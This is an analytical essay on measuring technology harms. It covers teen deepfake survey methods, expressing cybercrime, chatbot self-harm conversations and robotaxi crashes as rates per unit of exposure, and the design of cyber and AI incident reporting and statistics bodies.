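### A survey of sexual deepfakes

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of technology, published a survey in July 2026 on sexual deepfakes, which are fake nude or sexual images of real people. Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* describes a nationally representative sample of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of these, 44% had seen fake nudes or other sexualised AI imagery, and nearly one in five had made such content or knew someone who had. For a simple random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 44% would be about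 2.7 points.

Fowler, in *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes*, reports that nearly one in four of the teenagers who had seen such content said it showed them or someone they knew. That is about one in ten of all the teenagers surveyed. The press release from Common Sense Media (2026) says that almost a quarter "have seen it depicting themselves or someone they know", without saying a quarter of whom. A reader could easily take this to mean a quarter of all teenagers, which would more than double the result.

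The teenagers reported content that they believed AI had generated, but they may have been wrong. Someone who sees an image of a stranger can only guess how it was made, and may mistake a convincing deepfake for a real photograph or the reverse. The person in a fake knows that she never posed for it, but can't tell whether the maker used AI or ordinary editing software. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) allows for this uncertainty by counting images as AI "or otherwise" manipulated. The foundation's analysts confirmed more such images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

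Some victims can't report an incident because they don't know it happened. Education Week (2025) described an earlier survey in which 27% of the young people who had made such images said they had not shared them, so the people depicted may never find out.

People who make sexual deepfakes know whether they used AI. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a survey of more than 7,000 people in Australia, Britain and the United States, in which 3.2% said they had created, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes. Makers have a reason to deny it, which could make the figure too low, but false yes answers could also inflate a figure this small. If 1% of all respondents had falsely said yes as a joke, they would account for almost a third of the 3.2%, whereas the same 1% would hardly affect the 44%.

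The wording of a question can also make a result useless as a measure of prevalence. Turner reported on a survey of 1,700 people, commissioned by the British police, in which almost one in six said they had made a deepfake of any kind or would do so in future. That figure includes people who made one as a harmless joke and people who have not made one at all.

A better questionnaire would first ask what happened, without mentioning AI, for example whether anyone had made a fake sexual image of the respondent. It would then ask how the respondent knew that AI was involved. Someone who saw the app on a classmate's phone has much better evidence than someone who thought the picture looked odd. Publishing separate counts for the two groups would give a low estimate (the first group alone) and a high estimate (both groups together).

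### Diffuse harms

Researchers can sometimes measure harms spread so thinly that no victim can identify them. Suppose a lender's software refuses 12% of applicants from one ethnic group and 8% of applicants from another with the same incomes and debts. If 50,000 people from the first group apply, the software refuses 6,000 of them, which is 2,000 more than if it treated both groups equally. Nobody can say which of the 6,000 would otherwise have got a loan, so a database that requires a named victim would include none of the excess refusals.

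This works only if the two groups are alike in every other way that matters. If the first group also had less stable jobs, and the researchers had no data on this, job instability might explain some of the 2,000 refusals. The lender could use the software's records to run the same applications again, changing only the ethnic group or details that reveal it.

Other diffuse harms have no comparison group. For example, AI-generated articles may make people trust all news less, but almost everyone has seen some of those articles, and trust may also be falling for other reasons. When no usable data exist, Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking experts for a plausible range. They recommend giving no estimate if the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest or the experts can't agree.

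## Turning counts into rates

How dangerous a system is to use depends on both how much harm occurs and how much people use it, which is called exposure. Even a perfect estimate of harm is therefore not enough to measure the danger. For example, a town of 1,000 people with 100 violent crimes a year is more dangerous to live in than a city of 100,000 people with 1,000 such crimes. The city has ten times as many crimes, but the town has one for every 10 residents, compared with one for every 100 in the city.

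A rate is a count divided by a measure of exposure, the denominator. *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think* (Jardine, 2015) compares a town with a city to argue that cybercrime figures should also be expressed as rates. The internet was growing fast, so the number of attacks would be expected to grow even if each user was no less safe than before.

### Cybercrime and the size of the internet

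Jardine collected 13 measures of cybercrime for 2008 to 2014, including software flaws, attacks and the cost of data breaches. He divided each by several measures of the internet's size or economic value, such as the number of users, the number of websites or the volume of traffic. Two of the 13 measures show how much difference this can make.

| | 2008 | 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New software vulnerabilities | 5,562 | 6,549 | Up 18% |
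| New vulnerabilities per million internet users | 3.56 | 2.24 | Down 37% |
| Web-based attacks | 23.7 million | 1,433 million | 60-fold |
| Web-based attacks per million internet users | 15,160 | 489,757 | 32-fold |

The adjustment turns the rise in vulnerabilities into a fall. It only slows the growth in web-based attacks, because attacks increased sixtyfold while the number of internet users did not quite double. But attacks per user peaked in 2012, a year before the raw count did.

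Jardine found that every adjusted trend looked better than the raw one. This was bound to happen, because dividing a count by something that grows always reduces the count's growth. Six of the 13 measures switched from getting worse to getting better after adjustment, which is more informative.

The choice of denominator can determine whether a rate rises or falls. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, so the ideal denominator would be the number of programs in use, but nobody knows that number and Jardine had to use substitutes. Zero-days became more common per internet user but less common per website. Over the period, the number of websites grew more than fivefold and the number of users less than twofold, so any count that tripled rose per user and fell per website. Jardine preferred to divide by websites, because they run on a growing range of software, and listed zero-days among the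 improvements. Someone concerned about the risk to users could reasonably have listed them as getting worse.

Traffic is an even weaker denominator. Jardine's traffic figures were forecasts that Cisco, a maker of network equipment, had published in 2009 and 2010. Much of the growth in traffic also came from streaming video, which adds a lot of data but little risk. This growth in streaming may explain part of the 41% fall in attacks per gigabyte from 2012 to 2014.

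The counts came largely from Symantec and Kaspersky, which sell protection against attacks. A security company mostly sees attacks on its own customers, so it records more attacks as it gains customers. In *Mind the denominator*, Jardine (2018) recommended adjusting for the density of sensors as well as the size of the internet, but conceded that no adjustment can fix a bad measure.

No single denominator would suit every kind of cybercrime. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the Costs* (2025) suggests measuring fraud against individuals per head of population, and the ransoms that businesses pay relative to gross domestic product or a similar sum of money.

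Dan Geer, a security researcher, agreed in a 2015 column for USENIX, a computing association, that raw counts mislead. But he argued that the right denominator is the number of things that could have gone wrong, which nobody can count in a system as complex as the internet. He also thought that average rates give false comfort when a few enormous events cause most of the damage. In September 2001, a virus called Nimda was installing hidden entry points on computers across the internet. Geer wrote that emergency phone lines across the United States could have failed overnight if someone had used those entry points to spread an older virus, still available online, that made modems dial 911 repeatedly. Nobody thought of it, so the danger never appeared in any attack rate.

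### When every group improves and the average gets worse

A rate can also mislead when the mix of users or devices changes. *Sometimes Three Rights Really Do Make a Wrong* (Jardine, 2017) examines Simpson's paradox, in which the overall trend is the opposite of the trend in every group. Invented figures show how this could happen online.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 900 | 1,000 |
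| Share of computers that attackers hack | 2% | 1.5% |
| Smart devices, such as cameras and fridges | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of smart devices that attackers hack | 10% | 8% |
| Share of all machines that attackers hack | 2.8% | 4.8% |

In Jardine's simulated data, both kinds of machine became safer, but the overall rate still rose because smart devices are easier to hack and went from a tenth of all machines to half. The simulation shows that this paradox could explain worsening cyber statistics, but not that it does. The remedy is to publish a separate rate for each group, which requires counting both incidents and machines by group.

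### How many conversations could have gone wrong

The same problems arise in the study of chatbots and self-harm by Mengesha and colleagues, who estimated that there were about 4 million harmful conversations in 2025. They first estimated the exposure, which is the number of conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and then how many of those conversations were harmful.

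The researchers started with the number of people who use ChatGPT each week and multiplied it by the share of users in the United States, about 18%. To include other chatbots, they scaled this up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms, which fell from about 75% to about 60% over the two years. They filled in the months without data by assuming steady growth.

Next, the researchers applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI made that estimate for ChatGPT in October 2025, but the researchers used it for every month and every chatbot.

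The last input was the share of undesired replies. OpenAI had published how often its models gave "undesired" replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Based on these results, the researchers assumed that 60% of replies were undesired from January 2024 to July 2025, 20% in August and September 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, and 8% from October, after OpenAI updated it. The table applies these steps to the first and last months. The weekly figures in its last three rows follow from the researchers' assumptions.

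| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users worldwide | 140 million | About 850 million |
| Weekly US users of all chatbots | About 34 million | About 243 million |
| US users with a relevant conversation each week (0.15%) | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Assumed share of undesired replies | 60% | 8% |
| Harmful conversations each week | 31,000 | 29,000 |

Adding up all the months gives the yearly totals.

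| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | About 4 million | About 12 million | 3-fold |
| Harmful conversations | About 2.4 million | About 4 million | 1.7-fold |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | Down 44% |

The paper gives the change in the rate as 3 divided by 1.7 when it should be 1.7 divided by 3, but its answer of 0.55 is about right.

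The yearly totals don't show how harm changed within 2025. Under the researchers' assumptions, slightly fewer harmful conversations took place each week in December 2025 than in January 2024, even though seven times as many people were using chatbots. Most of the harm in 2025 came before the better model arrived in August. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method compares whole periods and cannot detect a rise followed by a fall.

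### How much rests on one company's figures

The 0.15% doesn't affect the rate, because it scales the harmful conversations and the relevant ones equally and cancels out in the division. If the true figure were 0.3%, both totals would double and the rate would still fall from 60% to 33%.

User numbers matter only a little more. The rate for 2024 is the 60% that the researchers assumed for every month of that year. The rate for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by how many people used chatbots each month. If use had been flat throughout 2025, the average would have been 40%. It was 33% because use was highest in the last months, when the assumed share was lowest.

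The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's results for its own models. Those results came from hard cases, so the share of bad replies in ordinary conversations may be much lower. If so, the totals are too high, though the trend may be unchanged. OpenAI also published no results for the models it offered before GPT-4o, and some people were still using those older models in 2024.

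Other companies may not have improved at the same pace. Suppose 60% of the relevant conversations in 2025 took place on ChatGPT, and other chatbots kept giving undesired replies 60% of the time. The overall rate would then have fallen to about 44% instead of 33%, and there would have been about 5.3 million harmful conversations instead of 4 million. That would still be an improvement, but a much smaller one.

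An average could also hide a group for whom things got worse, as in Simpson's paradox. Character.AI grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Services like it are popular with teenagers, and the services' characters tend to agree with users rather than challenge them. Most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues suggest studying teenagers or character services separately, but the companies have not published the data this would require.

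Conversations are an imperfect unit as well. In several of the reported suicides, the person had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. A denominator based on conversations counts such an exchange the same as a single question, even though it offers far more chances for a bad reply and safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. A rate per message or per hour of use might give a different trend.

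### Four trajectories and a fifth answer

Mengesha and colleagues sort each question into one of four trajectories, according to whether exposure and the rate of harm are rising or falling.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent attention and perhaps new rules |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Close monitoring, in case the safeguards fail |
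| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protection for the people still at risk |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue what seems to be working |

The researchers classified the self-harm question as mitigating. To test this result, they assumed that each estimate of harm could be too high or too low by a factor of two, and each estimate of exposure by a factor of 1.5. A program then drew random values, mostly within those ranges, and classified each draw. The researchers reported a 58.6% probability that the rate fell while use rose, a 9.8% probability that both rose, and a 31.6% probability that the question was unclassifiable.

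The 58.6% includes a deliberate reduction for doubt about the direction of the trend. Without it, the paper's formulas give about 82% for mitigating and 14% for escalating. The method divides only the difference between those two figures, 68%, among the four trajectories and assigns the rest to "unclassifiable". This is cautious, but the factors of two and 1.5 are rough guesses, so reporting 58.6% to one decimal place suggests more precision than the data can support.

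"Unclassifiable" is the right answer when nobody can tell which way exposure or the rate is moving. A regulator can use that answer to decide which data to ask for. A forced answer that the problem is receding could lead officials to stop looking at it.

### Attackers don't announce their attempts

The researchers chose this answer for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. No public source gives the number of attempted attacks, which would be the obvious denominator. They turned to yearly figures on incidents that the telecoms company Verizon compiles from investigators, insurers and police forces. At large financial firms, 87% of the incidents in one year's data and 96% in the next were confirmed breaches. These shares are probably so high because the firms dealt with failed attacks themselves and called in outside investigators only when they had lost data, not because attackers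 succeeded nearly every time.

Verizon's count of breaches was no clearer. Breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's records omitted the firm's size, and the organisations that supply Verizon with data change from year to year. The researchers estimated that there are roughly 1,500 to 2,500 large financial firms worldwide, but that number doesn't show how often those firms face attacks.

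Scams that use deepfakes to sell fake investments raise the same difficulty. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI published no comparable section on AI for 2024. Nobody knows how many fake offers Americans received in either year.

We can still divide the complaints by the 249 million American adults who use the internet, which gives about 193 complaints per million people in 2024 and 293 in 2025. These rates are a fair guide to how often people complain of investment fraud, but they rise as fast as the raw count because the number of internet users barely changed. They can't show whether people are getting better at spotting fakes. If the number of fake offers tripled while complaints rose by half, each offer was half as likely to succeed. Mengesha and colleagues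 suspected something like this was happening but left the question unclassified because they had no figures to support their suspicion.

### Crashes per mile

Automated vehicles have a much better denominator, which is miles driven. A car can crash on any mile, its computer records the distance, and the company that owns the car usually has the records.

The count is good too, because it comes from compulsory reports to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For self-driving vehicles, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers crashes that happen within 30 seconds of the system being in use and that, for example, cause an injury that needs hospital treatment, set off an airbag or cause a specified level of property damage. Mengesha and colleagues combined these reports with estimates of the distance driven.

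| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | 1.9-fold |
| Estimated miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | 3.3-fold |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 | Down 42% |

The researchers estimated a 91% probability that the rate fell while use rose, much higher than for chatbots. The mileage is the weakest part of the estimate, because they had to piece it together from an industry association's yearly totals and announcements by Waymo, the largest robotaxi company. To scale Waymo's miles up to the whole industry's, they estimated Waymo's share by averaging its 49% share of the industry's miles and its 68% share of the crash reports. The 68% is a poor guide to mileage, because it matches Waymo's share of miles only if Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's, which is one of the things a crash rate is meant to measure.

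The crash rate falls from 2024 to 2025 with either percentage, but the size of the fall depends on which is used. The rate was 9.4 crashes per million miles in 2024. For 2025, it is about 4.4 using 49% alone and about 7.5 using 68%.

In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026), of NHTSA, analysed 1,493 crashes, with duplicates removed, in which the automated system had been engaged during the 30 seconds before impact. Espeland (2026), also of NHTSA, dates the crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 and cautions that the figures are descriptive and not a claim about safety. The industry association put the total distance driven by May 2025 at 145 million miles, so the average over those four years was roughly 10 crashes per million miles. That is close to the estimate for 2024, although the periods don't match exactly.

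The federal crash count has no official mileage figure to go with it. In 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) asked NHTSA to require companies to report their miles in a standard form. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out rules that took effect on 28 April 2026, under which the state's motor vehicle department receives collision reports in line with the federal order as well as regular reports of miles driven. The department can then calculate collisions per mile without relying on press announcements.

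If a company moves its cars from city streets to motorways, its crash rate may change even if the software stays the same, because some miles are more dangerous than others. The California DMV will receive separate mileage for testing and deployment, which helps a little, but a fair comparison also requires knowing the type of road. NHTSA also revised its reporting order in 2025, so part of any change between the two years could come from the rules.

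### Why the total still matters

The number of crashes nearly doubled while the crash rate fell by 42%. Harmful chatbot conversations rose by an estimated 1.6 million a year while their rate fell by 44%. In both cases each use became safer, but use grew faster than safety improved. When use triples, the rate has to fall by two-thirds to keep the total constant. For the chatbots, that would have meant a fall from 60% to 20%.

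The rate and the total are useful to different people. Someone deciding whether to take a driverless taxi needs the rate, as does an engineer checking whether an update worked. A crisis line deciding how many counsellors to hire needs the total. Mengesha and colleagues warn that harm can be large and growing even when the trend is mitigating, and that a concentrating trend that affects many people may be more urgent than an escalating one that affects few.

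When a product is spreading quickly, its maker has an obvious reason to publish only the rate, and its critics to quote only the total. Neither figure shows the net effect on safety. If driverless taxis replace human drivers who would have crashed more often, crashes involving driverless cars can rise while crashes overall fall. Estimating the net effect requires a crash rate for human drivers on the same roads.

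Anyone who publishes an incident count should also publish the rate, the exposure used to calculate it, and how they estimated that exposure. Readers can then check the rate and recalculate it if a better exposure estimate becomes available.

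## Who should collect and publish the figures

Who publishes a count largely determines whether it comes with a rate and a clear explanation of the method. Cyber figures come mainly from regulators, statistics offices and public agencies that help victims. These bodies collect data for different reasons, which affects what they count, emphasise and keep secret.

### Three kinds of publisher

Britain's NCSC is an operational agency, and its figures describe its own caseload. It needs organisations to take cyberattacks seriously, so it has a reason to emphasise danger. After its count of nationally significant incidents fell in 2026, its chief executive warned of a sharp rise to come. The warning may prove right, but a statistician would have explained the fall first. The NCSC is also part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency exempt from freedom of information law, so outsiders can't obtain its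 case records to check whether staff rated similar attacks the same way from year to year.

The Information Commissioner's Office, a regulator, publishes figures on the data breaches that organisations report to it. It is mainly concerned with whether those organisations obey the law, so it counts a letter sent to the wrong patient in the same series as a ransomware attack. It can demand details that no journalist would get, but it has to keep much of an open investigation confidential. If it heavily fines a company for failing to report a breach, other companies will probably report more, which raises the count.

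A statistics office such as the ONS does not handle cases or enforce rules. In *Cybersecurity*, a report for the US Congress, Jaikaran (2023) explains that such an agency collects data to inform policymakers and companies, not to run its own programme. It keeps the identities of the people and organisations behind its data secret but publishes its methods. Its weakness is that it knows much less about each attack than the investigators do and usually publishes months later.

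In Britain, "official statistics" is a legal category with a code of practice that requires producers to announce release dates in advance, explain their methods and correct errors openly. The Cyber Security Breaches Survey and the ONS estimates of computer misuse are official statistics. The NCSC and the Information Commissioner's Office do not publish their incident figures as official statistics, and the £14.7 billion estimate of the cost of attacks is commissioned research.

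The label means that an independent body checks the work and can criticise it in public. In 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew its quality mark from police-recorded crime because of doubts about how reliably forces recorded offences. The NCSC's count has no such mark. The label does not make a figure accurate, however, and the Breaches Survey carries it with a response rate of 7%.

### The proposed Bureau of Cyber Statistics

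The United States has no statistics office for cyber incidents. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to devise a national cyber strategy, called for one in March 2020. It modelled its proposed Bureau of Cyber Statistics on the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which collects data confidentially from employers and others and publishes figures on jobs and wages.

Under the commission's draft law, the bureau would collect data on incidents and their effects, and work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on how to measure them. It could require organisations to report incidents and fine those that refused. Jaikaran explains that existing federal records mostly describe the attack, and seldom show what the victim lost or which defences worked. Members of Congress therefore have to rely on agencies' own claims when they decide which security programmes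 to fund.

Companies were wary because the systems that attackers break into may hold sensitive data that victims don't want to show the government. Existing law partly addresses this concern by restricting how federal statistical agencies can use and share the data they collect. Nobody had developed statistical models for analysing cyber data, which was another difficulty. Inside Cybersecurity's *Congressional Research Service report finds attributes, hurdles in establishing cyber statistics bureau* also mentions resistance from lawmakers.

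People also disagreed about where to put the bureau. The commission first suggested the Department of Commerce. A 2020 article in Lawfare suggested it could go under a national cyber director or in an independent agency. Later drafts moved it to CISA, which could reuse the staff and systems it was building to receive reports under CIRCIA. That would save money, but it would also put the statistics inside an operational agency that has the same reasons as the NCSC to emphasise danger. CISA had never done this kind of statistical work and would need new powers and help from existing statistical agencies.

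By October 2025 Congress had still not created the bureau. Ma and Montgomery (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, thought progress unlikely after President Trump removed senior statistical officials and the public temporarily lost access to some government data. That August, after a weak jobs report, Trump had dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the commission's model for the new bureau. The dismissal showed that the model agency was itself vulnerable to political pressure.

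### How one attack enters several totals

The United States has no central bureau, so American organisations report to many agencies. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 active federal reporting requirements at 22 agencies and expected seven more, according to IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex federal report finds* (2023). *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) quotes the department's finding that the agencies used 13 forms and 10 websites, and that only three agencies accepted another agency's form. State laws and foreign rules require further reports.

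The requirements also leave gaps. In early 2023, Jaikaran found eight critical sectors with no reporting rule of their own, including water, food and information technology. The communications rule covered only undersea cables. Some attacks were therefore counted in several totals and others in none.

In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that handles payments for American pharmacies and hospitals. The attack may have affected more than 110 million people, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024). An attack like this can appear in the health department's records of lost patient data, in a notice to investors, in complaints to the FBI and in the files of every state whose residents are affected. Agencies rarely have to share these reports with one another, so nobody has to work out which ones describe the same attack.

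Suppose 100 organisations each suffer one attack. If 40 of them report to one agency, 35 to two and 25 to three, the agencies receive 185 reports:

**40 × 1 + 35 × 2 + 25 × 3 = 185**

Adding the agencies' totals overstates the number of attacks by 85%. If a new law makes all 100 organisations report to CISA as well, the combined total rises to 285, although there are still only 100 attacks.

CIRCIA could have this effect once its final rule applies. The national cyber director has said that officials paid a lot of attention to fitting it into existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). Healey doubts that such efforts can succeed until governments decide what each report is for. A single form may suit neither an agency sending help, which needs a few facts within hours, nor a statistician, who can wait months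 for a full account.

Overlapping reports can be useful if someone matches them. American aviation authorities collect reports of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife through one main system and at least ten others. In a study that Wei and Heim cite, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported. Shared case numbers would make the same matching possible for cyber incidents.

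The federal council on incident reporting also asked Congress to exempt the reports from freedom of information requests, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Federal agencies seek to streamline hodgepodge of cyber reporting rules* (2023). An exemption would probably encourage companies to report, as confidentiality did in Danish aviation. But the public would then see only the totals that agencies choose to publish, so the quality of those totals would matter more.

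### Four proposals for AI incidents

AI incident reporting is new enough to avoid some of this duplication. In one proposal, Dixon and Frase, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), call for a single national framework that different agencies can adapt. Every agency would use the same classification, and an independent agency would investigate serious incidents, as happens after air crashes.

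*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo by Robusto for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a single voluntary hub at NIST. Companies may be more willing to report to NIST because it does not regulate them. The hub would accept reports of both incidents and hazards, using the OECD's definitions. People filing reports could choose to give their names only to the hub's staff.

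Wei and Heim's checklist for designing a reporting system covers seven choices: the system's goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close an event must come to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report. The OECD's common reporting framework is a template for the contents of a report. It uses the same definition of an incident as the OECD's monitor, and Sidhu and colleagues describe it as a benchmark meant for use across countries and industries.

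| Proposal | Who reports | Compulsory or voluntary | Who sees the reports | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase (CSET) | Companies, individuals, journalists and watchdogs | Both | An independent outside body | A standard set of information, and lessons from investigations |
| Robusto (ARI) | Developers, whistleblowers, researchers and people harmed | Voluntary | Staff at NIST | Guidance based on the reports; the memo sets no rules for publishing totals |
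| Wei and Heim | The designer chooses, and may need separate systems for different groups | The designer chooses | The designer chooses between open, confidential and anonymous reporting | The designer chooses |
| OECD framework | Each country or organisation decides | Each decides | Each decides | Each decides, but shared fields make the results easier to compare |

Dixon and Frase's scheme is the best basis for a statistic because it would combine several sources under one classification. It is also the most ambitious, since Congress would have to create new duties and a new investigative agency. Robusto's hub would be easier to start, but it would produce weak statistics. Its form would let reporters provide a lot of information while requiring as little as possible. This would suit an employee who is nervous about giving a warning, but if half the reports omit the date or the type of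 system, nobody can calculate trends over time or by type of system. The number of reports to a voluntary hub would also rise and fall with publicity.

McGregor recommends that governments start more narrowly, by collecting only AI security incidents. Governments have long experience of sharing security data, while a public record of harm is harder to get through a legislature because it could help people sue powerful companies. A bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the main terms and set out a path to federal reporting. Starting with security is politically sensible, but the count would omit both the bromide poisoning and the wrongful refusal of a benefit. McGregor asks governments to label such data as AI security incidents. If they later add other harms, they should keep the security series separate.

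### Should an AI regulator keep the count?

A regulator can require companies to report incidents, demand their logs and penalise those that fail to report. It may also be the only body with the legal power to get information about failures inside an AI developer. Making companies report to a second office would repeat the problem of duplicate cyber incident reporting in the United States. America's road safety regulator shows that collection by a regulator can work, because its compulsory crash reports provide a better count of incidents for automated driving than exists for any other use of AI.

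The main objection to having a regulator collect the figures is that it would ask organisations to report candidly and then decide whether to penalise them. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals require opposite designs. The threat of a fine makes a compulsory system work but can discourage people from reporting to a voluntary one, which is why American pilots send their voluntary reports to NASA instead of the aviation authority.

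A regulator also has an interest in the number it publishes, because a falling count suggests that its rules work and a rising one supports a request for more staff. Even an honest regulator will find it hard to persuade people that these incentives did not affect how it defined an incident. Its count will also leave out any company or harm outside its legal powers.

These objections mostly concern publication, so it is probably best to split the work. The regulator would collect the compulsory reports, a body without power to punish would collect the voluntary ones, and a statistics office would match the two and publish the result. The office would need individual records. Jaikaran warns that when the collector has combined the data to protect privacy, later analysts lose detail and depend on the collector's methods. For example, they could not remove duplicates or recount old cases under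 a new definition.

Splitting the work has drawbacks. Two more organisations would hold sensitive files, and the statistics office would have to learn enough about AI to question the regulator's decisions. A small country might do better to leave the count with its regulator and have an outside statistician audit it each year.

### Which AI reports will lead to public totals

California will be an early test. Under the law that Counsel Stack reproduces, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents, beginning on 1 January 2027. The state's own list, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives the same first due date. Public.Law's *Government Code section 9795* shows that state agencies must also post such reports on their websites, so the public will be able to read this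 one.

The companies' original reports will stay secret, because the law exempts them from public records requests. The summary must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. CalMatters (2025) points out that anonymity will hide which models are dangerous. There are so few large developers that even a total could identify one. If there were only two incidents in a year, Cal OES might decide it could say almost nothing about them.

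Two details of the law could distort the total. The summary covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public, so the count could change with how much time its staff have. Cal OES can also designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as California's, and developers could then comply by following it instead. The federal rule would not have to require reports to California, so if several developers switched, the state's total could fall to zero without any change in safety.

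European Union law imposes no equivalent duty to publish a total. Providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident. The Commission should therefore receive both sets of reports and could publish a combined count, but it would have to remove duplicates where one failure affected several countries.

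New York's final law uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, according to Sidhu and colleagues. This makes the two states' figures easier to compare, but it also means one event can be counted in both. If each state reported three incidents in a year, there could be anywhere from three to six separate incidents, and anonymised summaries would not show how many.

### A specimen release

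A good release gives readers enough information to avoid such mistakes. The example below uses an invented country and invented figures. It covers one harm in 2027, serious poisonings and medication errors after people followed a chatbot's advice. The last column lists the failure in cyber statistics that each field would help prevent.

| Field | Specimen entry | Cyber failure it guards against |
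|---|---|---|
| Definition and version | A poisoning or medication error after a patient followed health advice from a general-purpose chatbot. Version 1.0, unchanged since 2026 | The US federal total fell by more than half in 2016, when the counting rules changed |
| Unit | One patient, however many reports describe the case | The MOVEit attack on three federal agencies was one campaign, three major incidents or 2.6 million people |
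| Threshold | Death, or at least one night in hospital | The US federal total mixes serious breaches with staff breaking computer-use rules |
| Source | Compulsory hospital reports, and voluntary reports from developers and the public | British fraud reports from one trade body rose 79% mainly because its members became more involved |
| Reports received and accepted | 640 received: 410 from hospitals, 150 from developers and 80 from the public. Staff accepted 450 | The NCSC's serious cases more than doubled in 2025 while the reports it received fell, with no account of how staff chose cases |
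| Duplicates removed | 130, leaving **320 patients** | A sensor and an employee could each report the same federal incident |
| Exposure | About 1.6 billion health conversations, from developers' logs (plausible range 1.2 to 2.0 billion). Rate: 0.20 patients per million conversations | Raw counts of software flaws rose while the number per internet user fell |
| Known gaps | Patients whose doctors did not ask about chatbots, and models that people run on their own computers. Hospitals that asked every poisoning patient found 2.5 times as many cases | Companies that never discover a data theft can't report it |
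| Revisions | The 2026 count was 250 at first publication and is now 280 | A 4% correction to the 2022 federal total nearly doubled the next year's growth rate |
| Access for researchers | Approved researchers can study records without names in a secure facility | Outsiders can't re-rate the NCSC's cases to see whether its standard changed |

The fairest comparison is between the first published counts for each year, which rose 28%, from 250 to 320 patients. Comparing 320 with the earlier year's revised count of 280 would show a rise of only 14%.

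The release would also give the previous year's exposure, 1 billion conversations in this example. The rate therefore fell 20%, from 0.25 to 0.20 patients per million conversations. But the drop isn't certain, because if there were only 1.2 billion conversations in 2027, the rate rose slightly, to about 0.27. A headline saying that chatbots had become safer would need to include that range.

The entry on gaps gives a rough idea of how many cases go uncounted. If the hospitals that asked every patient were typical, the true number of patients would be nearer 800 than 320. They may not be typical, since a hospital that has already seen several such cases is more likely to start asking. The statistics office could test this by choosing hospitals at random.

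If the office changed the definition, to include voice assistants for example, researchers with access to the records could check how it linked the old figures to the new ones. In *A Bureau of Cyber-statistics*, Clark and claffy (2021) urged researchers who measure the internet to join the debate about the American bureau. Similarly, people who study AI failures could help design the fields in these records before the first release.

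Cal OES could include most of these fields in its first summary without naming a developer. Exposure would be the hardest to include, because the state doesn't have to ask for it on its incident form and a company could argue that its usage figures are a trade secret.
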